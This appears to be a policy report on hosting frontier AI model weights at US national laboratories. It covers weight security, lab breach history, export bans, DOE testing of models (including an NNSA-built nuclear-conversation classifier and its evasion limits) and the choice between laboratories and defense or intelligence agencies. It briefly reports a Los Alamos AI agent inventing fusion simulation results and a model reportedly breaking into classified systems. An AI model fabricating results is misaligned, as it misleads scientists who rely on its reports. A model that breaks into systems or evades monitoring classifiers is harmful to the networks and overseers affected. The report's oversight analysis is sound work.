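| Likeliest way in for a thief | An insider or an infected drive | A stolen password or a software flaw |

Isolating computers from the internet doesn't stop every attack. In 2008 malicious software on a flash drive got into the US military's classified networks, and Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, also reached computers that weren't online.

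Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report. A system at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. One at level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading cyber powers, and one at level 5 might stop even their top-priority operations.

At level 5, according to Thiergart and colleagues' draft, the weights would sit in an "enclave", a small part of an isolated network that runs only approved and digitally signed software. A physical limit on outgoing data would make theft slow even if every other protection failed. Two people would have to approve critical operations, and nobody would enter the most sensitive rooms alone.

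Venado has an isolated network and cleared staff, but researchers from three laboratories share the machine. It runs their physics simulations in addition to o3, which puts more software near the model's weights. Los Alamos may have separated the part of Venado that runs the model from the rest, but it hasn't said so publicly. The chips are also a weakness. Even Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than Venado's, rely on the computer's main processor to keep intruders out of their memory, and chipmakers' protections don't cover physical attacks.

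Open machines are meant to run outsiders' programs, which makes them harder to defend. In May 2020 intruders with stolen logins broke into supercomputers in Britain, Germany and Switzerland. But scientists can use a model without access to its weights. Argonne could put the weights in an enclave that a few administrators maintain and let everyone else send questions through a service like Argo. Its experience with supercomputers would be relevant, since NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) bases its advice for AI data centers on supercomputer design.

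### Lost tapes, open fences and failed audits

In 1999, investigators found that Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, had moved computer codes for simulating nuclear weapons from a classified network to an unclassified one and copied many of them onto portable tapes. Prosecutors brought 59 charges but never proved that he had spied for anyone. He pleaded guilty to one count in 2000, and investigators never recovered several of the tapes. Separating the networks did not stop an employee with legitimate access from moving large, valuable files off the classified one, and an insider might take a model's weights the same way.

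More security failures followed. In 2000 two hard drives containing weapons data disappeared from a Los Alamos vault and turned up behind a photocopier. In 2004 the laboratory stopped nearly all its work to look for two classified disks that turned out never to have existed. In 2006 police on a drug raid found classified documents and a flash drive in the home of a former contract worker at the laboratory. In 2012 guards at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee failed to stop three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, from cutting through the fences and reaching the building where the plant stores enriched uranium.

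In July 2025 hackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, a program for sharing documents, to get into DOE systems, including some at the NNSA. DOE said the attack affected very few systems, and there was no public evidence that the intruders took classified information. Microsoft linked the wider campaign to Chinese groups.

Auditors keep finding more routine weaknesses. DOE's inspector general reviewed 29 locations between January 2024 and May 2025. ExchangeMonitor's *Inspector General says NNSA fixed some weaknesses in unclassified cyber program* (2025) reports that the department had closed 19 of 63 earlier recommendations. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026) reports 33 new findings for fiscal 2025, 13 of which repeated findings from earlier years. Some of the findings involved people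 with access to systems they didn't need. Managers at two locations rejected nine of the 73 recommendations.

Two other reviews are more directly relevant to AI. In December 2025 the inspector general reported that DOE had no department-wide framework for governing AI and cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026) summarizes an audit by the accounting firm KPMG, which found outdated security terms in contracts and an incomplete inventory of the department's computer systems. Outdated terms matter a great deal at laboratories that contractors run. The department accepted all eleven recommendations.

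*Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, examined the NNSA, the department's nuclear weapons agency. It found that the agency and its contractors hadn't fully adopted six basic practices for managing cybersecurity risk, and that the agency had little assurance that subcontractors were protecting sensitive information.

The inspector general's two annual reviews cover unclassified systems, so they are poor evidence about Venado's network but much better evidence about the kind an open laboratory would use.

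### Foreign scientists at the laboratories

Chinese citizens held about 2,100 jobs at the national laboratories in fiscal 2025, according to DOE figures in a June 2026 letter from Senator Lee's office. That is about 4% of the laboratories' workforce, which DOE's *Diversity, Equity & Inclusion at the DOE National Laboratories* puts at more than 50,000. About 1,300 more had long research assignments, and there were about 1,900 short visits. Chinese citizens also used the laboratories' shared scientific facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely, though one person may account for many of these.

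Foreigners of all nationalities make up a much larger share of junior researchers. In 2023, 55% of postdoctoral researchers at federally funded research centers were on temporary visas, according to NCSES's *Field of research of postdocs at federally funded research and development centers*. Those centers include 16 of the 17 national laboratories and some that work for other agencies. The American Institute of Physics reports that the laboratories had around 40,000 foreign users in fiscal 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia.

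Rules on access by foreign nationals vary widely by laboratory. Under the Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran may not enter non-public areas of the three weapons laboratories. The energy secretary or the head of the NNSA can grant a waiver but must certify to Congress that it serves national security.

The other laboratories can admit them after checks by DOE's counterintelligence office. At Berkeley Lab, reviews for people from "sensitive" countries take up to 60 days, and staff must pass again every two years. People from China and other "countries of risk" also need approval from an under secretary or a designated official to work with technologies on DOE's restricted list.

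Outside scientists who do research at DOE's user facilities are exempt from the extra review for restricted technologies, though they still go through the other checks. These facilities include the supercomputer centers at Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley. If Argonne put a frontier model on a supercomputer at its user facility, a Chinese user could face a lighter review than a Chinese employee working on a restricted technology elsewhere in the laboratory. DOE would need to close this gap before it hosted an unreleased model there.

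Some politicians would go further. At a Senate hearing in February 2025, Paul Dabbar, a former under secretary for science, said that Chinese citizens employed at DOE laboratories had stolen inventions and taken them to China. He suggested extending the weapons laboratories' ban to all 17 DOE laboratories (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk*, 2025). According to the Washington Free Beacon, a bill called the GATE Act would bar citizens of five countries unless DOE and the FBI cleared them.

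At the 2025 hearing, Senator Martin Heinrich stressed that much of America's scientific expertise comes from abroad, and that Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe came to the Manhattan Project from enemy countries. He was also worried about American staff, because the administration had just laid off 1,800 DOE employees, many of whom he said held high clearances. MeriTalk reported that Geraldine Richmond, another former under secretary, warned that such cuts could make it easier for foreign governments to recruit staff.

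Nationality is a crude test of who might steal a model's weights. Lee was a US citizen, and so was the worker with the flash drive. Foreign nationals can also pose a risk. In 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who worked at Google, with stealing its files on AI hardware. But strictly limiting who can reach the weights protects against disloyal employees of every nationality, and it lets thousands of foreign scientists keep querying the model.

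### What a ban like June's would do to an open laboratory

An enclave wouldn't help a laboratory comply with restrictions like those of June 2026, because those restrictions covered use of the models as well as possession of the weights. US export law can treat giving a foreigner access to technology as an export, even inside the United States. The Commerce Department's letter required a license before any foreign person could have access, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

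Commerce addressed the letter to Anthropic, so the letter might not have bound a laboratory that ran its own copy of the model. Commerce could also have written to the managing contractor, or DOE could have ordered the laboratory to comply.

Argonne would then have had to sort its users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check nationality. Laboratories could start from the central record DOE already keeps of foreigners with access. But the laboratories' rules count green-card holders as foreign, while export rules normally don't, so blocking everyone on that record would exclude too many people.

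If the proportion of visa holders at Argonne is similar to the national figure, about half its postdocs would have lost access to the model. Teams that included visa holders would have had to keep the model out of shared work or do that work without some colleagues. The ban would have had little effect on Los Alamos's classified network, where nearly every user is a citizen. Repeated bans of this kind would therefore push companies' models toward the weapons laboratories.

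### Are companies and spy agencies any safer?

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts security at frontier AI companies at roughly RAND's level 3, which isn't designed to stop a foreign state. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally disclosed information about its Mythos Preview model and, later that month, accidentally published source code for its programming tool, Claude Code. In April, on the day Anthropic launched Mythos Preview for selected organizations, an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach the model. None of these incidents is known to have exposed weights.

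AI companies have been improving their security. *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that developers' staff sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. By February 2026, Anthropic was limiting outgoing data and allowing only approved programs to run. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice falls short of level 5, and that companies will probably automate AI research before they reach that level.

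Private AI companies' biggest disadvantage compared with the laboratories is in vetting people. Thiergart and colleagues, whose advisers include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, doubt that private employers can screen staff well enough without the government's help. Weapons laboratories already employ cleared staff and have their own counterintelligence officers. David Feith told Congress that much of the most sensitive technology has moved from government laboratories into private companies, and that the country's security agencies need to follow it. Former officials gave the House Intelligence Committee a similar warning in July (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

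Defense and intelligence agencies are better protected than most companies, but they have suffered worse losses than the laboratories have recently. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, took a huge number of secret files in 2013. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools, and the next year other attackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. A CIA employee took a large collection of the agency's hacking tools, and WikiLeaks published details in 2017. In November 2026 the FBI was investigating an apparent breach of its national criminal justice database, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Investigating Apparent Hack of Its Key National Criminal Justice Database* (2026).

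The closest precedent for a stolen model is the theft of the hacking tools, which were taken from the agencies that would be the laboratories' main rivals for early access. Based on this record, a classified machine at Los Alamos doesn't look like a worse place to keep weights than the NSA.

All these defenses may be weaker than they were a year ago. Senator Mark Warner said in June 2026 that the head of the NSA had told him Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all the classified systems it was tested against, some within hours. No agency has confirmed this, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. If the claim is even partly true, a laboratory should use such a model to search its own network for flaws before accepting the next model's weights.

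## Can the laboratories both test models and use them?

The laboratories already do both. The NNSA has tested Claude for nuclear dangers, and Los Alamos has tested OpenAI's models in a biology laboratory. The laboratories' scientists also use the same companies' models at work. Testing gives DOE a stronger claim to early access than an ordinary customer has. But a department that relies on a model for its science has a reason to judge it leniently. DOE's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted nuclear power and judged its safety until Congress broke it up in 1974. That history suggests the laboratories can do both jobs if the officials who act on the test results aren't the ones who want to use the model.

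### Why a company can't run the nuclear tests alone

A company can check whether its model writes working attack code by running the code, but it has no similar check for answers about nuclear weapons. An Anthropic employee who reads a confident answer about warhead design can't tell whether it is a dangerous secret, something from a public textbook or nonsense. Asking an expert with a clearance doesn't solve the problem, because just confirming that the answer is right could reveal classified information.

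Radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, depend less on secret physics. The useful secrets about them are more likely to be intelligence on what terrorists or hostile states have tried.

The NNSA has staff who know both kinds of secret and computers on which they can legally enter them. Wendin Smith, who then ran its counterterrorism work, told Axios in November 2024 that this expertise was "uniquely situated" for such tests. By then the NNSA had been testing Claude in a top secret environment for seven months.

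### What became of DOE's testing mandate

In October 2024 President Biden made the NNSA's role official in a national security memorandum, NSM-25. The Commerce Department would lead voluntary, unclassified tests for most dangers, and DOE would lead on nuclear risk. According to the White House (2024), DOE was to build a facility for classified and unclassified tests, with automated questions, a system for human testers, and legal and technical ways to move a company's model there quickly. Testers would examine each model as delivered and, where appropriate, after extra training meant to bring out dangerous abilities.

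| Deadline | DOE's task |
|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | Seek to develop the ability to test models rapidly for nuclear and radiological risk |
| 22 April 2025 | Complete first evaluations of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it |
| 22 May 2025 | Help plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats |
| 21 July 2025 | Send the president a first annual assessment, and start a pilot project for the chemical and biological tests |

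Every deadline fell after President Trump took office. The memorandum stayed in force for another 17 months, and the NNSA kept testing Claude, but its facilities lagged behind the plan. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* describes a $28.4 million grant to the NNSA from the fund, a federal program for upgrading computer systems. One reason it gives for the grant is that limited infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". The project began in December 2025, about ten months after DOE was supposed to have that ability. The grant also pays for wildfire tracking and for software used in radiation emergencies, and the fund doesn't report how much goes to AI.

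In June 2026 President Trump replaced NSM-25, a Biden memorandum, with one that applied the Genesis Mission to national security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and said it had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". The public text of the new memorandum doesn't assign nuclear testing to anyone. The White House asked the Department of Defense, acting through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence to write standard methods for testing AI in national security. DOE has a part in planning a test range and in joint exercises with companies.

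A classified annex, due by September, may have given the nuclear work back to DOE. The new memorandum also does not change any agency's legal powers, so the NNSA can keep testing models for any developer that agrees. DOE's undated web page *AI: Strengthening National Security at DOE* still describes the department as the government's lead for nuclear and radiological tests. But DOE no longer has a public presidential order to do this work, with deadlines and a yearly report.

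### A filter for nuclear conversations

A year of NNSA testing led to a classifier that Anthropic could use on its own servers. The classifier, which the company announced in August 2025, is an AI system that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about reactors, medicine or policy.

The NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could share everything with the other. As Anthropic describes the work, the NNSA first wrote a list of warning signs, at a classification level that let it share the list with the company. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier, invented test conversations based on NNSA examples, and sent the agency the classifier's scores. NNSA experts checked the scores against the correct labels, Anthropic made improvements, and they repeated the cycle. The final test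 set had more than 300 invented prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries in the test and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. Since all its errors were missed weapons queries, these figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were weapons queries. A set of 300 prompts would then have contained only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless prompts would have about a one in five chance of flagging none of those 80.

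That matters because real traffic has the opposite balance. If users had a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 100 dangerous ones, a 2% false alarm rate would produce 20,000 false alarms alongside about 95 correct ones. The same collaboration also produced both the test prompts and the list of warning signs, so the result is weak evidence of whether a skilled person who knows how to avoid those signs would be caught.

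When Anthropic tried the classifier on a percentage of Claude's real traffic, it raised false alarms about people discussing current events during a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, had enough context to recognize these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending dangerous prompts without knowing it was switched on. Anthropic considers the classifier successful in practice, but it hasn't published detection or false alarm rates for real conversations.

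The company planned to share the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build their own version with the NNSA.

### Ten beginners in a biology laboratory

Biology presents a different problem because much of the relevant knowledge is public, and what usually stops a beginner is a lack of laboratory skill. A written exam can't measure whether a chatbot makes up for that lack.

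In July 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a study with Los Alamos in which experts and novices would carry out safe laboratory tasks with help from GPT-4o. The model could take input from a camera and give spoken instructions for the steps. The plan included a voice system that OpenAI hadn't yet released.

The study that appeared 17 months later, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), was a much smaller pilot with ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Each had two tries at getting *E. coli* bacteria to make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The procedure is routine and takes about three days.

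| Result | With o1 | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first try | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two tries | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Final test found proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

These numbers are too small to establish whether o1 helped. Even if it had been useless, its users would have had at least as large a lead on the first try about a quarter of the time by chance. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, and the task was too easy for the comparison, since most people managed it without AI. Los Alamos National Laboratory had already said in *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) that the findings show ways AI can raise beginners' skills. The paper more cautiously calls the results "consistent with" such an effect.

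The team learned more from watching volunteers use the models. In early trials with the version that could see and speak, the model kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers also found the voice and camera distracting and went back to text. o1 did not invent red buttons, but its answers were so long that they slowed volunteers down. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that developers could hinder malicious beginners by having models refuse to explain how to operate particular laboratory machines.

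A private group has since run a trial 15 times as large. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps of making a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the AI users got further on many intermediate steps. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, so it can't show what current ones would do.

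The national laboratories are therefore much less essential in biology than in nuclear testing. An outside group with money and a suitable laboratory can run a better trial than Los Alamos did, unless the test involves classified threats. Romero-Severson and colleagues also concede that nobody can repeat such experiments for every new model. OpenAI had released o3 and GPT-5 by the time the team's results for o1 came out.

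### The bill that would send weights to DOE

All of this testing depends on companies agreeing to it. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 29 September 2025 that would make testing compulsory and put DOE in charge. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would give the secretary of energy 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program.

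The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act. Their developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over whatever the program needs, which could include code, training data and weights. DOE would run classified tests for dangers such as use by foreign adversaries, deception of the models' operators and loss of human control. These tests would include attempts to break the models' safeguards. DOE would also have to give Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and propose options for managing superintelligence, and those options could include nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

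A developer that refused to take part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day and could not release its system. The minimum fine adds up to $365 million a year, about 7% of the revenue threshold for the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties.

This proposal comes closer than any other to putting an internal-only model inside a laboratory. A company would have to take part even before releasing a model, because it counts as a developer once it takes steps to start training. The secretary could therefore ask for the weights of a model that only the company's staff use. The company might reply that such a model isn't "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", which the definition requires it to be, and a court would have to decide.

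Even so, DOE would receive the weights for evaluation, and the bill doesn't mention using them for fusion research or software repair. DOE also couldn't fail a model, so a developer that cooperated fully could still release its model after an alarming report.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A year later, after employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly warned about their companies' products, the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the November elections, and President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. No vote has been reported since. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

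### What users notice and testers miss

The best argument for combining the roles is that people who rely on a model find faults that nobody thought to test for. The fusion researchers at Los Alamos found their AI agent inventing simulation results when a link happened to break during their work. The volunteers in the biology study came across the red buttons, and the classifier's trouble with Middle East news appeared only once real users were talking to Claude.

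Testers also help users, because a cleared physicist who has spent months trying to get secrets out of a model knows which of its answers a colleague shouldn't trust. Few people have the necessary clearance, nuclear knowledge and experience with AI, so a rule that made them choose between testing models and using them could leave both jobs short of staff.

### Would DOE report bad news about a model it needs?

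DOE's testing and buying of models have been closely linked from the start. The NNSA worked with Anthropic for over a year on how to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), and the classifier grew out of that work.

Los Alamos has an even closer relationship with OpenAI. It tested the company's models in the biology study and runs o3 on Venado. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) mentions that the two also work together on designing proteins and catalysts. These ties, along with the computing credits that companies have pledged to Genesis, would give a laboratory manager several reasons to keep a developer happy.

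*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that this entanglement also gives foreign hackers more to steal and more ways in. There is no public case of DOE softening a test to protect a supplier, but most results are secret, so outsiders probably wouldn't know if it had.

The biology study had some safeguards against a conflict of interest. Los Alamos paid for it from its own research funds, an ethics board reviewed it, and the paper discloses that OpenAI provided the models and technical advice. The paper also reports the red buttons, even though they were not good publicity.

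### The lesson of 1974

In 1954 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission the job of both encouraging a civilian nuclear industry and licensing that industry's reactors. By the early 1970s, engineers at Oak Ridge and at the government's reactor testing site in Idaho doubted that the emergency cooling systems in new power plants would work. Their superiors were more interested in the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it burns, and moved money to it from safety research on ordinary reactors.

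At long public hearings that began in 1972, some of these engineers testified against the AEC's safety standards. In 1973 the AEC forced out Oak Ridge's director, Alvin Weinberg, who had pressed it on reactor safety and disagreed with it on other matters. The AEC tightened the cooling standards that year, but it had lost too much trust. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC, giving licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and weapons work to an agency that DOE absorbed in 1977.

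In this episode, the laboratories' experts used the technology, found the fault and reported it, but the officials above them didn't want to hear it. Congress responded by moving the decision to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and leaving the experts at the laboratories. The commission has paid the laboratories for safety research ever since.

DOE remained responsible for safety at most of its own nuclear sites. In 1988, after years of trouble at the weapons plants, Congress set up the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee them from outside the department. The board can't give DOE orders, but it can investigate and make recommendations, to which the secretary of energy must respond publicly. A similar board for AI could see the classified test results and object if DOE ignored them.

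The comparison with the AEC has limits. The AEC could approve a reactor, while DOE has no power to approve or block an AI model, so a lenient test does less direct harm. DOE also has several suppliers, so it can criticize one more easily than the AEC could criticize nuclear power as a whole. Scientists who use a model also have a reason to report its faults, because those faults affect their own work.

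These replies are weaker for the 2025 bill. The secretary would be in a position close to the AEC's, running the Genesis Mission, which needs the companies' cooperation, while also writing the reports Congress would use to set permanent rules for those companies.

Pressure can also make a tester harsher. When the president turned against Anthropic in early 2026, the NNSA sent the company stop-work orders within days. An administration that wanted to punish a developer could press DOE's testers to find its model dangerous, and the classified evidence would be hard to challenge.

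The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the June executive order because the head of the NSA helps set the standard for a dangerous model and then decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centers assess models, because they don't depend on developers' money and so have no stake in the outcome. Most of the national laboratories are federally funded research centers, but by that reasoning a laboratory that accepts OpenAI's credits shouldn't assess OpenAI's models.

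The weapons laboratories Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's warhead designs, and they could check each other's AI tests in the same way. But both use OpenAI's o3 on Venado, so neither is a neutral judge of OpenAI.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a cleaner division, borrowing from DOE's system for sorting nuclear facilities by hazard. The laboratories would join other agencies in defining levels of danger for AI models, and independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards. Where nuclear secrets are involved, some examiners would still have to come from the NNSA. Congress could pay the NNSA examiners from a separate budget and keep them out of decisions about buying models, while the laboratories' physicists continued to use the model. It could also have the examiners send their findings to the Commerce Department and congressional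 auditors at the same time as to the secretary of energy.

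## Are scientific laboratories a safer recipient than defense or intelligence agencies?

A science laboratory such as Argonne is a safer recipient for an early model than the Department of Defense or the NSA, mainly because it has no troops or surveillance network for an official to combine with the model. It is also less able to counter misuse by a company. If company insiders used a model to attack government networks, Argonne could warn people, but the NSA could help defend the networks. The best host therefore depends on whether the person misusing the model works for a company or for the government.

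### What the Department of Defense already has

In July 2025 the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The companies were to develop AI agents for combat, intelligence and office work.

The contracts stayed secret until The Intercept, a news site, sued for them. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents, many heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would improve "military advantage" or military decisions, and those prototypes became the basis for the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that company engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon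 on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing.

On 9 January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo. It was published by what the administration calls the Department of War (2026), and it gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. A company that accepts this language can't forbid any use the law allows. According to Defense One (2026), a use of AI then has to meet only the legal standard the department applies to force in general. Anthropic's refusal to accept such terms led to the ban of February 2026.

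Hegseth also wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. That would be much faster than the installation of o3 at Los Alamos, but the public would still have the models first.

Most War Department employees use commercial AI models through GenAI.mil, a website that opened in December 2025 with a special version of Google's Gemini. The site handles sensitive but unclassified information, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. By the end of August 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used it, according to Fortune (2026). The department added ChatGPT and Grok that week, more than six months after OpenAI announced in February that ChatGPT was coming.

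On 1 May the Department of War announced agreements with SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says the companies will deploy their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Anthropic is not on the list. By 10 September the department had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models, according to Under Secretary Emil Michael.

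### What the intelligence agencies have

Claude Gov, the version of Claude that the Department of Defense has used since March 2025, is also meant for intelligence work. Anthropic passed an 18-month security review to get Top Secret clearance for its facilities, and its terms allow foreign intelligence analysis and some kinds of intelligence collection.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's two remaining restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't directly see how the military used the model, so it would probably have learned of a breach only if someone told it.

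The NSA has gone further with Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws. In June 2026 about six Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to adapt Mythos for intelligence work, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Small Wars Journal's *NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026). Nobody has confirmed whether the NSA uses the model to attack foreign networks.

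The NSA also has more influence over unreleased models than the published rules suggest. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the agency examines these models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. He writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and he compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, points out that the June order on early access expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance. If VandeHei is right, the NSA already does much of what supporters of a counterweight would want from a government body, but it does so in secret, and the laboratories have no comparable role on record.

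### Why a host's other powers matter

The main reason to prefer a laboratory is that someone who wants to seize power with a model also needs people, data or weapons. The Department of Defense has more of these than any other institution in the country, whereas a laboratory such as Argonne has scientists and supercomputers.

In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) warns that the Defense Department regularly acquires huge commercial datasets containing personal information about Americans, and that no law prohibits it from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. "Any lawful use" therefore allows a great deal. Suppose the department bought the location records of ten million phones. A team of analysts could follow only a small fraction of the owners, but a model could search the whole set for everyone who attended a certain protest. That would be far more intrusive, even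 though the purchase might be just as lawful.

The White House memorandum of June 2026 forbids national security agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for civil liberties. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* notes that the administration's earlier directives avoided such restrictions. But the ban adds little protection against surveillance that is already lawful, and the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

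The memorandum could also discourage suppliers from objecting. It says that no company should be able to disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or keep the military from using it. It also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies. The military has good reason not to want weapons that their manufacturers can switch off, but a company that tried to stop an abusive surveillance program could lose its government business.

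Sending a new model to Argonne wouldn't leave the Defense Department without AI models, because it already has them from many suppliers. This limits what choosing a civilian host can achieve. The choice matters mostly in the weeks or months before a model's general release, when only the host and the company have it.

The laboratories aren't isolated from the military either. A president could order Argonne to share its model, and Hegseth's strategy says his department will use the platform that DOE is building for the Genesis Mission. But misusing a model held at a science laboratory would take longer and have more witnesses. An official who wanted to use it against Americans would have to bring in surveillance data that the laboratory doesn't hold, or send the model elsewhere. Either step would involve people who don't normally do such work, and some might object.

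Warren doesn't propose another recipient, and VandeHei doesn't mention DOE. The Federation of American Scientists comes closer because it wants federally funded research centers to assess models. The case for making a science laboratory the main user is therefore an inference from what each institution can do, and no experiment has tested it.

### Who can judge what a model does?

Laboratory scientists can often tell a real result from a plausible fake, as the Los Alamos team did when its AI agent invented fusion data. Together, the laboratories cover physics, chemistry, biology, materials and computing. The NSA's expertise is narrower, so a laboratory would probably be better than the NSA at checking a company's claim to have designed a new catalyst.

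On security, VandeHei takes the opposite view. He says the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the top models (attack them to find weaknesses) and to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. He is probably right about encryption, but the NSA is not the only agency that can red-team models. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, also evaluates unreleased models, and the weapons laboratories know more than the NSA about warheads. The NSA's code-breakers might not notice that a model had become dangerous in biology.

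The science laboratories also publish much of their work, which gives outsiders a chance to find mistakes. For example, because a federal cryptography standard was public, two Microsoft researchers were able to show in 2007 that its random number generator could contain a back door, a hidden weakness that lets its designer read protected messages. NIST, the civilian agency that issued the standard, did not advise people to stop using the generator until 2013, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness.

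The advantage of openness has limits. A laboratory that discovers how to attack the power grid shouldn't publish the instructions, and a company's license may forbid the laboratory to publish anything about an unreleased model. The weapons laboratories have little of this advantage.

Another argument for laboratories is that their discoveries benefit many people. The Department of Energy says applications for the first Genesis projects came from all 50 states. Even Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects, on subjects including fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026).

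Military research can benefit civilians too. The Department of Defense funded the network that became the internet and built GPS, though both took years to reach the general public. Scientific benefits, such as a better fusion reactor, are a good reason to give researchers a model, but they do little to restrain a company and nothing to stop an insider from breaking into a bank.

### What can defense and intelligence agencies do that a laboratory can't?

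OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) argues that the people responsible for defending the country should have access to its models. The argument is strongest for the NSA, which protects classified networks and would be among the first targets of an attack with a powerful model. The NSA will find it hard to prepare for such an attack if it has never used the kind of model the attacker would use.

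In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. According to VandeHei, the NSA then warned the public sooner than the companies had expected and gave organizations specific instructions. A Department of Energy laboratory could have checked the mathematics, but it has no authority to tell the rest of the government to change its encryption.

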